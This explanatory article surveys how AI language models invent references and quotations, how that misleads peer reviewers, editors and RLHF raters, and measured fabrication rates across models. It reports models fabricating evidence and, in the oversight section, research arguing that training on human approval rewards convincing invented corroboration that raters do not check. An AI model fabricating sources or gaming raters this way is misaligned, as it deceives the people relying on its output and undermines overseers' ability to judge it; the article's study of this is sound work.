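# Fabricated corroboration in AI model outputs and how it misleads human overseers

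## What fabricated corroboration is, and what a citation is worth as evidence

Fabricated corroboration is invented evidence that an AI language model offers to support a claim. It is usually a reference to a work that does not exist or a quotation that does not appear in the cited text. It is a form of what AI researchers call hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements. Readers use sources to decide how far to believe the surrounding claims, so an invented source can make those claims seem better supported than they are.

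A typical example appears in the reference list of a paper at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference. The entry is for "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering* for 2023. The title is specific, the journal sounds real and the entry follows the usual format. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, searched Google Scholar, the computer science index DBLP and other large databases and found no such article. They think a language model wrote the entry, partly because the author names are so generic. They infer this from the entry's style, not from any record of how the citing authors, whom they do not name, compiled the list.

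### Inventions, misuses and the checks that find them

An invented reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Researchers also call it a hallucinated, ghost or phantom citation. In law, the equivalent is a citation to a case that no court decided. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a plaintiff without a lawyer who cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" to a federal court in Nevada.

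Studies define hallucinated references differently, which matters when comparing their counts. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all of its essential details: title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. A reference to a real paper can fail that test. For example, Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, describes one that drops two of the paper's authors, adds a researcher who was not among them and names the wrong conference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, check only whether a work with the cited title exists, so the same reference would pass. This narrower definition of hallucination is more useful for judging evidence, because a reader can still find a real paper from a garbled reference.

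Garbling can also make a real work look invented. Xu and colleagues found a reference to a conference paper by Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane that did not appear in Google Scholar or DBLP searches. A long manual search located the paper under a considerably different title. An unmatched reference, one that an automatic search cannot link to any known work, may therefore be either an invention or a garbled reference to a real work.

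An invented quotation attributes words to a person who never said them or a text that doesn't contain them. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested language models on programming requests that included theoretical impossibilities and made-up software components. One model, gpt-oss 120B, backed a fabricated answer with a quotation it attributed to the Intel manual. Liu and colleagues describe a court case in which a plaintiff quoted a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct and credited it to *Chambers v. NASCO*. The decision is real and well known, but it doesn't contain that sentence.

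An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not say what the writer cites it for. In another filing that Liu and colleagues collected, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly what a defamatory statement said and where it came from. The decision contains nothing on identifying the speaker's defamatory words. Such citations are easiest to miss when the cited work is on the right subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) focuses on legal authorities that discuss the correct topic but make a different point. A reader who skims such an authority for familiar terms will find them.

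Two checks deal with these faults. An existence check means looking up whether the cited work or quotation exists. It catches invented references and gives a definite answer because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a cited work either exists or does not. It also catches invented quotations, but only if the checker can search the full text; a catalogue entry for *Chambers v. NASCO* would not show whether a passage quoted from the case is real.

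A check that a cited paper exists should compare at least the title and the authors, because a working link can lead to the wrong paper. Ansari describes references whose links lead to a real paper by other people on another subject. A reader who only checks that the link opens a paper has not confirmed that the cited one exists. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test set for citation checkers, includes similar false references that pass a lookup of the DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article) and are exposed only by comparing titles.

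A support check means reading the cited work to see whether it backs the claim, which is the only way to expose an unsupported citation. It takes longer than checking that the work exists, requires some knowledge of the subject, and gives less clear-cut results. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) applies both checks to the citations that AI models give when answering biomedical research questions. For most of the models, the cited papers almost always existed, but some did not support the statement they were cited for, and many supported it only partly.

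Overseers must decide whether to run these checks. An overseer is anyone who must judge whether a model's output is right, such as a peer reviewer, an editor, a judge reading a brief, or a researcher working from an AI-written summary. Some overseers take part in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores in place of a person's. A rater who gives credit for a citation without looking it up can therefore affect other outputs too, because the reward model is trained on that rating.

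### Why people take citations on trust

Most readers don't have the time or training to repeat the work behind the claims they read. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on others is still rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, like countless other things, without holding the evidence himself, but he had good reason to think that someone else had done the inquiry. He argued that a person who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred to people who knew more.

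Hardwig counted such reasons only as evidence that the expert knows what he or she is talking about, not as evidence for the claim itself. More recent philosophers tend to accept a reliable person's word as evidence in the ordinary sense. Hardwig also stated that the chain of appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence, and this condition applies on either view. An invented reference does not meet it at all. A reader who defers to Brown and Wilson on watermarking is relying on research in an article that does not exist.

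People also trust citations because producing them used to take effort. Signalling theory in economics, which *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) summarises in a study of written messages, holds that a signal is more credible when sending it takes more time or effort, or puts more of the sender's reputation at risk. A writer once had to at least come across a paper somewhere to list its authors, journal, volume and pages. This never guaranteed that the writer had read it, since scholars have long copied entries from one another's lists, but inventing a convincing bibliography by hand was tedious and risked disgrace.

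A language model can produce a citation in seconds. The best measurement of how such ease affects a written signal comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied job applications on an online platform. Before language models, applicants who put in more effort wrote proposals that carried stronger signals. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, more effort went with weaker signals. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the same is happening to scientific manuscripts, where correct formatting and smooth prose used to suggest effort. Applying this to references is an argument by analogy, but there is no obvious reason they would be exempt, since their rigid format is easy to imitate.

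### The likelihood ratio of a citation

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a citation should move a reader. The quantity to look at is the likelihood ratio: how much more often a citation appears beside true claims than beside false ones. In symbols, where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B:

likelihood ratio = P(citation | claim true) ÷ P(citation | claim false)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out the rule for using it. The reader starts with some odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by the ratio:

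odds after seeing the citation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Doctors use the same calculation to work out how strongly a positive test result supports a diagnosis. If a test comes back positive for every patient, a positive result is no evidence of disease, even when the printout looks official.

To apply this to citations with made-up numbers, suppose a careful writer looks for sources and cites only those they find. The writer finds real, supporting sources for 60 of every 100 true claims and, because some papers are mistaken, for 20 of every 100 false ones. The ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. A reader who gave a claim even odds before seeing the citation should now give it odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

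If a model does the writing instead, it cites the same real sources where they exist and invents sources for the rest, so every claim, true or false, has a citation. The ratio is then 100 ÷ 100, or 1, and a reader who checks nothing should stay at 50%. This is true even though many of the citations are real, because the reader can't tell which ones are.

A model that invents citations only occasionally still does much of the same harm. If it fills half of the gaps, citations appear beside 80 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones. Because false claims have more gaps to fill, the ratio falls steeply, from 3 to 1.33, and the reader should be about 57% confident that a cited claim is true.

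Readers can recover the information by looking the references up. With the model that fills every gap, references that pass an existence check accompany 60 true claims and 20 false ones, so their ratio is 3 again. References that fail accompany 40 true claims and 80 false ones, so their ratio is one half, and a reader who began at even odds should now give the claim a 33% chance of being true. In this setup, an invented reference is mild evidence against the claim it accompanies. But if the model fills the gaps with real papers that have nothing to do with the claim, every reference passes the existence check, the ratio returns to 1, and only checking whether the paper supports the claim will help.

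A citation's value as evidence depends heavily on how readily the model produces references for false claims. *HALoGEN* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, tests this with prompts that ask for references supporting inaccurate statements. It looks up the returned titles to check whether they exist, but does not test whether the real ones support the statement.

### When several sources agree

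People rarely stop at one source. A claim with three citations looks better supported than a claim with one, and often it is, but how much better depends on where the three citations came from. Assume even odds again, and a likelihood ratio of 3 for a real source.

| What the three citations are | Calculation | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent real sources | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
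| Three copies of one real source | 1 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three copies of one invention | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

All three cases can look alike on the page. An overseer who mistakes three copies of a fabrication for independent confirmation will be 96% sure of a claim that has only a 50% chance of being true on the evidence.

The factors of 1 for copies follow from a proof in Goldman (2001), *Experts*, which asks whether a layperson facing a dispute should side with the larger number of experts. Write H for the claim, X for the event that one person endorses it and Y for the event that another does. The likelihood ratio of the two endorsements together is a product:

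[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

If the second person is a blind follower, Y is certain once X has happened, whether H is true or false. The right-hand bracket is then 1 ÷ 1, and the follower adds no evidence. Goldman showed that someone who repeats the first opinion only 80% or 40% of the time also adds no evidence, as long as the rate is the same for true claims as for false ones. He called this person a non-discriminating reflector. An author who copies a reference from another paper's list without opening the work is a good example, because they would have been just as likely to copy it if the claim were wrong.

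Philosophers dispute how widely this applies. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objects that real people seldom copy blindly, an objection Barnett sets out and answers in *Belief Dependence*. In Barnett's example, a student in a logic exam peeks at three classmates' answers. Beth and Chad give the same answer and Anna gives a different one, but Chad copied from Beth. If Chad had first checked Beth's reasoning, or just satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement would be worth something as evidence.

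Barnett accepts that and proposes a test that allows for it. Under this test, the agreement of several people is worth no more than one opinion if an observer could have predicted it with certainty. The test also covers people who never copy from one another. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chick by one method and a single person who uses a different, equally reliable method. When they disagree, the millions count for no more than the one, because they were all bound to give the same answer.

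Lackey's exception adds little support for a fabricated reference that later papers repeat. Chad could check Beth's reasoning because she had written it down. Nobody can check "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" that way, because the paper doesn't exist. A later author could at most have vetted the paper that cited it, and a search for the reference itself would have found nothing. Each further citation is therefore a sign that another author either didn't look for the paper or found nothing and cited it anyway.

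## Three views of how serious the problem is

Researchers, editors and conference organisers agree that language models invent references, but they disagree about how much harm this does. Some see the invented references as clerical errors that careless authors let through. In their view, the papers' findings usually still hold, and lookup tools and penalties will remove the errors. Others argue that the harm accumulates, because invented references from many papers enter databases, where later authors and AI models pick them up. Some researchers who study how people supervise AI see a failure of oversight, because training models to win the approval of people who don't look sources up can reward convincing false evidence.

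### Invented references as clerical errors

GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, examined 4,841 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2025. It found at least 100 invented references in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. The conference's board responded in a January 2026 statement to the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026), who published it in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Even if about 1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the board wrote, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a common format for reference lists, and the model might have got the details wrong.

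*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports a similar case at the journal *PNAS*. Two researchers in Israel had the ID numbers that PubMed, the main biomedical database, assigns to the papers they wanted to cite. They asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the numbers into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references in their commentary matched nothing in public databases. *PNAS* retracted the commentary in July 2026 and also objected to an AI-generated figure that broke its rules.

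People who take this view want penalties in proportion to the fault. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared the offence to speeding, which shouldn't bring the death penalty. He agreed that readers should think less of authors who include invented references, but added that "mistakes happen". Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, favours correction over retraction when a paper has one or two invented references that are incidental to its main findings. He told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*).

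Publishers' policies generally make authors responsible for their references. Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that authors must answer for the accuracy of everything they report, including references. Her journals reject papers with inappropriate invented references, even after accepting them. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that Springer Nature withdraws such submissions, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors leave the conclusions intact and don't suggest wider misconduct. The preprint server arXiv threatens authors with a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026).

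Critics of the NeurIPS board reject the distinction between a paper's references and its content. A post on a statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), argues that conferences should treat invented references like invented experimental results, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. The comparison is strongest where a paper's conclusions depend on its references. It is weaker for an experiment, whose measurements don't change when a reference in the introduction turns out to be false. Naddaf and Quill report that David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, would count invented references as misconduct in literature reviews and studies of citation patterns if the references serve as data for the conclusions.

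An invented reference can still be a warning about the rest of a paper. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors could trace the fault to something harmless, such as a translation tool, and show that the rest of their work was reliable. More often, he said, the references reflected broader problems with the content. GPTZero's co-founder Edward Tian told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or had involved heavy AI use. The board's statement is therefore correct but limited. The findings may well be valid, but an editor who discovers an invented reference has a reason to examine them.

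Penalties also depend on someone enforcing them. Research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Journals can be slow to correct a paper even when the fault is public. A November 2025 paper in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* credited a co-founder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, with a *Nature* article that does not exist. The journal had not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

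### Harm that accumulates

Zhao and colleagues oppose the clerical view. They write that their audit points to a "systems-level concern", whereas scientists have mostly discussed invented references as individual carelessness that editors can detect and regulate one manuscript at a time. Their argument starts with how the invented references are distributed. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. If a few offenders were responsible, most of the growth should be in papers full of unmatched references.

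This distribution is strong evidence against blaming a small group of offenders, but it is consistent with carelessness, since thousands of authors who each miss one bad entry would produce the same pattern. It also makes penalties harder to apply, because reviewers have little reason to suspect a paper with one false reference among fifty.

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways invented references could multiply once published. Authors and automated tools build on earlier reference lists, and developers train new models on open-access papers that contain the invented references. Scholarly search engines may make both problems worse. Google Scholar contains citation-only entries, which have no document behind them and exist only because other papers cite the title. Someone who checks an invented reference there may find an entry and conclude that the work is real.

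The audit itself is vulnerable to this problem. It accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing a work with the same title. That rule is reasonable for obscure books and reports that databases miss, but it would also accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

Some of the harm appears only when many invented references accumulate. Xu and colleagues point out that these references add nonexistent works to the citation network that analysts use to calculate journal impact factors and researchers' h-indexes. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references name real scientists, they favour prominent ones, who have about 69% more publications than the scientists credited in comparable real references. A consistent bias across tens of thousands of misplaced credits could affect who looks influential. Xu and colleagues also fear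 that researchers will have to replace their ordinary trust in citations with systematic suspicion, which would take up honest authors' and reviewers' time as well.

The most serious version of the argument comes from medicine. Topaz told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that in his audit, the rate of fabrications was about 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Review articles inform systematic reviews, which inform clinical guidelines, so an error could reach a doctor who never saw the original paper. Affected papers also remain in the literature without a warning, and other authors continue to cite them.

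Topaz's own experience suggests that carelessness is an incomplete explanation. He used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references because he knew that such tools invent things. A journal editor still found an invented reference.

It is less certain how much of this harm has already occurred. Zhao and colleagues write that the inventions "may compound", but their count of citation-only entries does not show how each entry arose. Several authors could have copied one invented title from each other, or models could have separately given each author the same plausible title.

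### A failure of oversight

The argument about oversight concerns how models learn to offer evidence in the first place. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three scores that an output can receive in RLHF:

- R\* measures what developers actually want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it may take experts with unlimited time.
- R(human) is the rating from an ordinary person, usually under time pressure.
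- R(train) is the score that training uses, typically from a reward model.

Training raises R(train). If raters tend to believe answers that come with plausible evidence, a model can raise both R(train) and R(human) by supplying such evidence, without raising R\*. Wen and colleagues find it ironic that RLHF, which is supposed to control AI, might lead people to believe they are in control when they aren't.

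A small calculation with made-up numbers shows why occasional checks may not be enough. Suppose raters approve a wrong answer 40% of the time when it has no source, and 60% of the time when it has a convincing one. If they never look sources up, the model gains by inventing one. Now suppose they look up the source for a fraction c of answers and reject every answer whose source doesn't exist. The approval rate for a wrong answer with an invented source becomes:

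0.6 × (1 − c)

This stays above 40% until raters check one third of answers. If they checked one in five, the model would still score higher by inventing corroboration, unless they penalised an invention more heavily than an ordinary wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues tested the general idea with models that answered questions about stories and wrote programs. They report that one way the trained models defended wrong answers was by fabricating evidence. The experiment did not involve scholarly reference lists, so applying its results to them is an inference.

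In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll criticise the experiment but agree that it is "clearly true" in theory that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They add that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They dispute whether, and how strongly, standard training on paid raters' judgements produces the same result. They think faults in the experimental setup inflated the reported effect.

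### Where the views are compatible

One case from 2026 fits all three accounts. Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who works on detecting fabricated papers, that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He told Naddaf and Quill that he didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint.

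Brett Duane, one of the article's authors, called the entry a corrupted citation that began as a language model's suggestion and entered the draft by accident. He said it did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected it in March. This clerical account may be entirely accurate. But Google Scholar had already counted the garbled entry as a citation of Cabanac's work, which is how errors enter databases. Duane also said that the authors had independently verified the references ChatGPT helped them find, so they and the journal both missed the error. The case doesn't show whether ChatGPT's training made such an entry more likely.

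Individuals and organisations combine the views too. Topaz wants small lapses treated leniently but worries about their combined effect. The chairs of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, rejected over 100 accepted papers for citing non-existent works. In their statement, they hold authors responsible for every reference, which fits the clerical view, but they also warn about "propagating ghost references". Zhao and colleagues expect that automatic checkers could substantially reduce fabrications in science if publishers adopt them.

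### Five questions that divide them

The views conflict mainly in their predictions. No single proponent has made all of the predictions below, but they follow from the arguments above.

| Question | If inventions are clerical errors | If the harm accumulates | If oversight is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do newer models invent fewer references? | Yes, and published inventions will decline after a delay | Perhaps, but those already published stay in circulation | Yes where developers check sources in training; elsewhere false support persists |
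| Does training on human approval make inventions more convincing? | No, or too little to matter | The argument works either way | Yes, unless raters look sources up |
| Do readers and professionals check? | Professionals will, once neglect is costly | Too rarely to catch inventions spread thinly | Too rarely, and unchecked sources win undeserved trust |
| Do inventions spread by copying? | Seldom; most stay in one paper | Yes, with help from databases and models | Possibly, but the first reader is already misled |
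| How much can automatic checks catch? | Nearly all inventions | Most for now, fewer as databases fill with false entries | Inventions, but not real sources that fail to support the claim |

Recent evidence on newer models favours the clerical view. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited were fake, and found that recent models rarely fabricated citations, though some still did. Turner (2026), in the commentary *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the best models as "at or approaching zero". Published papers will lag behind the newer models because biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, as Topaz told 林.

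This decline counts against the simplest version of the oversight argument, according to which models trained on human approval should keep inventing references as long as raters accept them. Its defenders can reply that developers now test for invented references, so training instead rewards fabricating evidence that is harder to check. That reply could fit almost any result unless someone tests it directly by comparing how often people accept wrong answers before and after training.

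Evidence about checking has to be separated by who does the checking. Journal staff with software and a policy to enforce may catch most fabrications, while a paid rater with three minutes per answer catches few. The clerical view could then be right about journals and the oversight view right about training.

Writers were copying references from one another before language models existed. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay discusses a non-existent paper that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar, and cautions that a model may not have been its source. The example shows that an invented reference can spread widely, but not that this is typical. How invented references accumulate depends on the reproduction number, which is the average number of later documents that repeat an invented reference because of one document that contains it. If this number is below 1, each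 chain of copies tends to die out, although new inventions can still add to the total. If it is above 1, the copies multiply even if models stop inventing references.

Even publishers that use automatic checks disagree about how far to trust them. 李 and 梅 report that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they already use such tools and had found no invented references in their published papers. Kleinert, whose journals also screen submissions, told 林 that existing tools cannot always identify highly realistic AI-generated references. Even if the tools caught every invented reference, unsupported citations would remain, and Zhao and colleagues consider those more common.

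## How and how often models invent sources and quotations

If the clerical view is right, newer models will invent fewer references. How far they can improve depends on how a model produces a reference. A model writing from memory builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each token according to how likely it is to come next. It doesn't consult a catalogue of publications, and it follows the same procedure whether the finished reference is right, partly wrong or wholly invented.

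### How a model assembles a reference

Suppose someone asks for a source on protecting software with watermarks. The request makes words such as "watermarking" and "source code" likely in a title. After such a title, a software journal is a likely venue and a recent year is a likely date. Common surnames are a safe continuation if the model has no particular authors to recall. The result could easily be the article by Brown and Wilson that doesn't exist. The probability of the whole reference is a product:

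P(title | request) × P(authors | title) × P(venue | title, authors) × P(year | title, authors, venue)

Every factor can be high for a nonexistent work because each measures only how well a part of the reference fits the parts before it. No step compares the finished reference with a list of real publications.

A model remembers more of a real reference when its training text repeated that reference more often. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 generate 100 computer science references and checked them by hand. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so each tenfold increase in citations brought a similar gain. Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced records almost word for word. It recalled titles and first authors most easily, needed far more repetition for venues and numbers, and had hardly learned publication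 years.

A much larger test supports the point about first authors but not the one about years. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The year was right in 96% of them, but the author list was right in only 52%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the co-authors.

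Partly wrong references are more common than pure inventions in some tests. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored references from ten models by how closely they resembled works in three databases, with most of the weight on the title. Of the 29,028 references that did not match, 58% were probably real papers with errors, 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, 5% loosely resembled real work, and 6% resembled nothing in the databases.

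Some invented references combine real details from different papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes "Frankenstein" references, which join bibliographic details from several papers, among those GPTZero found at NeurIPS. Others GPTZero found have placeholder authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith", or the arXiv number of an unrelated paper. One model that Topaz and colleagues tested gave the exact title of a published study on fat tissue and the heart, but with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

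A model rarely invents the same reference twice. Xu and colleagues repeated their requests and counted how often a title had already appeared. For GPT-5, 51% of the valid references repeated an earlier title, compared with 4% of the invented ones. Different models also rarely invent the same reference. In Naser's audit, titles that only one model produced matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87% for titles that two models produced.

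Topaz and colleagues also gave models published passages that had contained an invented reference, and the models generally invented a different one. These results make it less likely that an invented title with many citations arose because models kept inventing it for different authors. They don't rule it out, since 23% of DeepSeek's invented references in the test by Xu and colleagues repeated an earlier title.

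### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models invent things by looking at two stages of training. In pretraining, a base model learns to imitate a large body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to answer questions and follow instructions.

The argument about pretraining concerns facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model either saw it in training or has to guess. Titles are similar, and when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes an earlier version of the argument and gives references to nonexistent articles as a leading example of the problem.

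To estimate how many such facts a model lacks, they use an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many facts never appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, a base model's error rate satisfies:

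error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

As a made-up example, suppose that 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear once. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the floor is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is zero. A request for a title has far more wrong answers, so the 0.005 term would be close to zero.

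The proof assumes that correct answers are random and independent of one another. Real titles are not random because they reflect a paper's subject, which makes a model's guess more plausible but seldom right. The floor applies only to base models that fit their training text well. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are not inevitable in general, because a model could output "I don't know" whenever it lacked the answer.

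They argue that models seldom do so because of the tests that developers optimise them for. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 30% sure of a reference then scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from guessing is:

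p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, and the 30% guess now loses 6 points on average.

Most models behave as though abstaining earned no credit. Topaz and colleagues found that 24 of 26 models declined fewer than 3% of requests for a reference. Claude Opus 4.8, an exception, declined 52%, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. It invented a reference in response to only 10% of all requests, or 21% of the references it supplied. Abstaining can therefore reduce the number of invented references, but this result does not show that test scoring is why other models keep guessing.

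### Measured rates for models writing from memory

Walters and Wilder's 2023 test, which Queen and Zou later repeated, also included GPT-4. That model invented 18% of its references, about a third of the rate for GPT-3.5, as Naser recounts. Three larger tests from 2026 found that models invented anywhere from about a tenth to almost all of their references.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science. They could read 331,809 of the 375,440 references they requested, and half of the readable ones had titles that matched no known work. People checked 400 of these unmatched references by hand and found 392 untraceable or otherwise invalid. The share of unmatched titles was 14% for DeepSeek, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Longer lists did not consistently raise this share, so the models were not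 simply running out of real papers to list.

The ten models Naser tested produced 69,557 references, and the share that failed to match ranged from 11% for GPT-5 mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures overstate how often the models invented sources. An AI model with web search looked up 75 of the references that had narrowly failed and judged 71 of them real. Counting all the narrow failures as real cuts the overall rate from 42% to 17%, and the rates for individual models then range from 9% to 24%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a reader who wants to know whether a source exists.

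In a harder test, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. The models invented a reference in 55% of the 24,518 responses, and rates ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B. Among the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of references with every detail correct, at 55% of its responses.

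The 35% figure and Queen and Zou's finding that recent models rarely fabricate citations come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. In Walters and Wilder's original test, models had to write short literature reviews and could choose papers they knew well. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular gap, and 50 of their 69 passages had originally contained an invented reference, so a suitable paper may not have existed. The clerical view's prediction therefore holds better for broad requests than for specific ones. The newest model in the test dates from May 2026, so later models may do better.

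### Why the rates differ so much

Asking for references strongly affects how often models invent them. When Naser put the same questions to the ten models without asking for references, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this more closely with 900 questions on law, science and medicine, comparing models before and after post-training and changing only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models but lowered it in three original base models, and the two changes differed by 48 percentage points.

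Part of this is unsurprising, because a model that offers no references can't invent any. Naboulsi also included a prompt that asked for an equally long answer without citations. Asking for citations had a larger effect than asking for length, by 28 points in his corrected analysis but only 13 in his preregistered one. People who ask for sources so that they can trust an answer may therefore receive more invented evidence.

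Models are also less reliable when citing recent work. All ten of Naser's models failed more often when he asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, by 19 percentage points overall. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references dated 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Models released in 2025 could have been trained on few of that year's papers, but they still produced references dated 2025.

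Rates differ between fields in a similar way. Across the 13 models that Xu and colleagues tested, the average rate was 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. In Naser's audit, the rate was 27% for language technology and AI and 50% for structural engineering. He suggests that training text includes a lot of AI research, through preprints and blogs, whereas structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This fits Niimi's finding about repetition, though neither he nor Niimi could inspect the training text.

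Larger models generally do better. Topaz and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick gave a real paper with a working identifier in 37% of responses, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout in 2%. Newer models do not always do better. In Naser's audit, the fabrication rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o mini to 11% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### What search fixes and what it leaves

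A model with web search can read a paper's details instead of recalling them. If it copied those details exactly, invented works would nearly disappear. But *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that connecting a model to a database does not guarantee exact copying, because the model still writes the reference itself and may corrupt the details while processing the search results.

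*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured citation errors in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search switched on. Each model received the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and was asked to write a BibTeX entry for each paper. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

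The errors tend to occur together in the same entries. If they had fallen independently on the eight or so scored fields in each entry, only about a quarter of the entries would have been fully correct (0.836⁸ ≈ 0.24). Rao and Callison-Burch found that the title, authors and venue were often all wrong because the model had described a different work. In other entries, only one field was wrong, such as a page number. Readers can usually still find the source despite a wrong page number, but an entry for a different work sends them to the wrong evidence.

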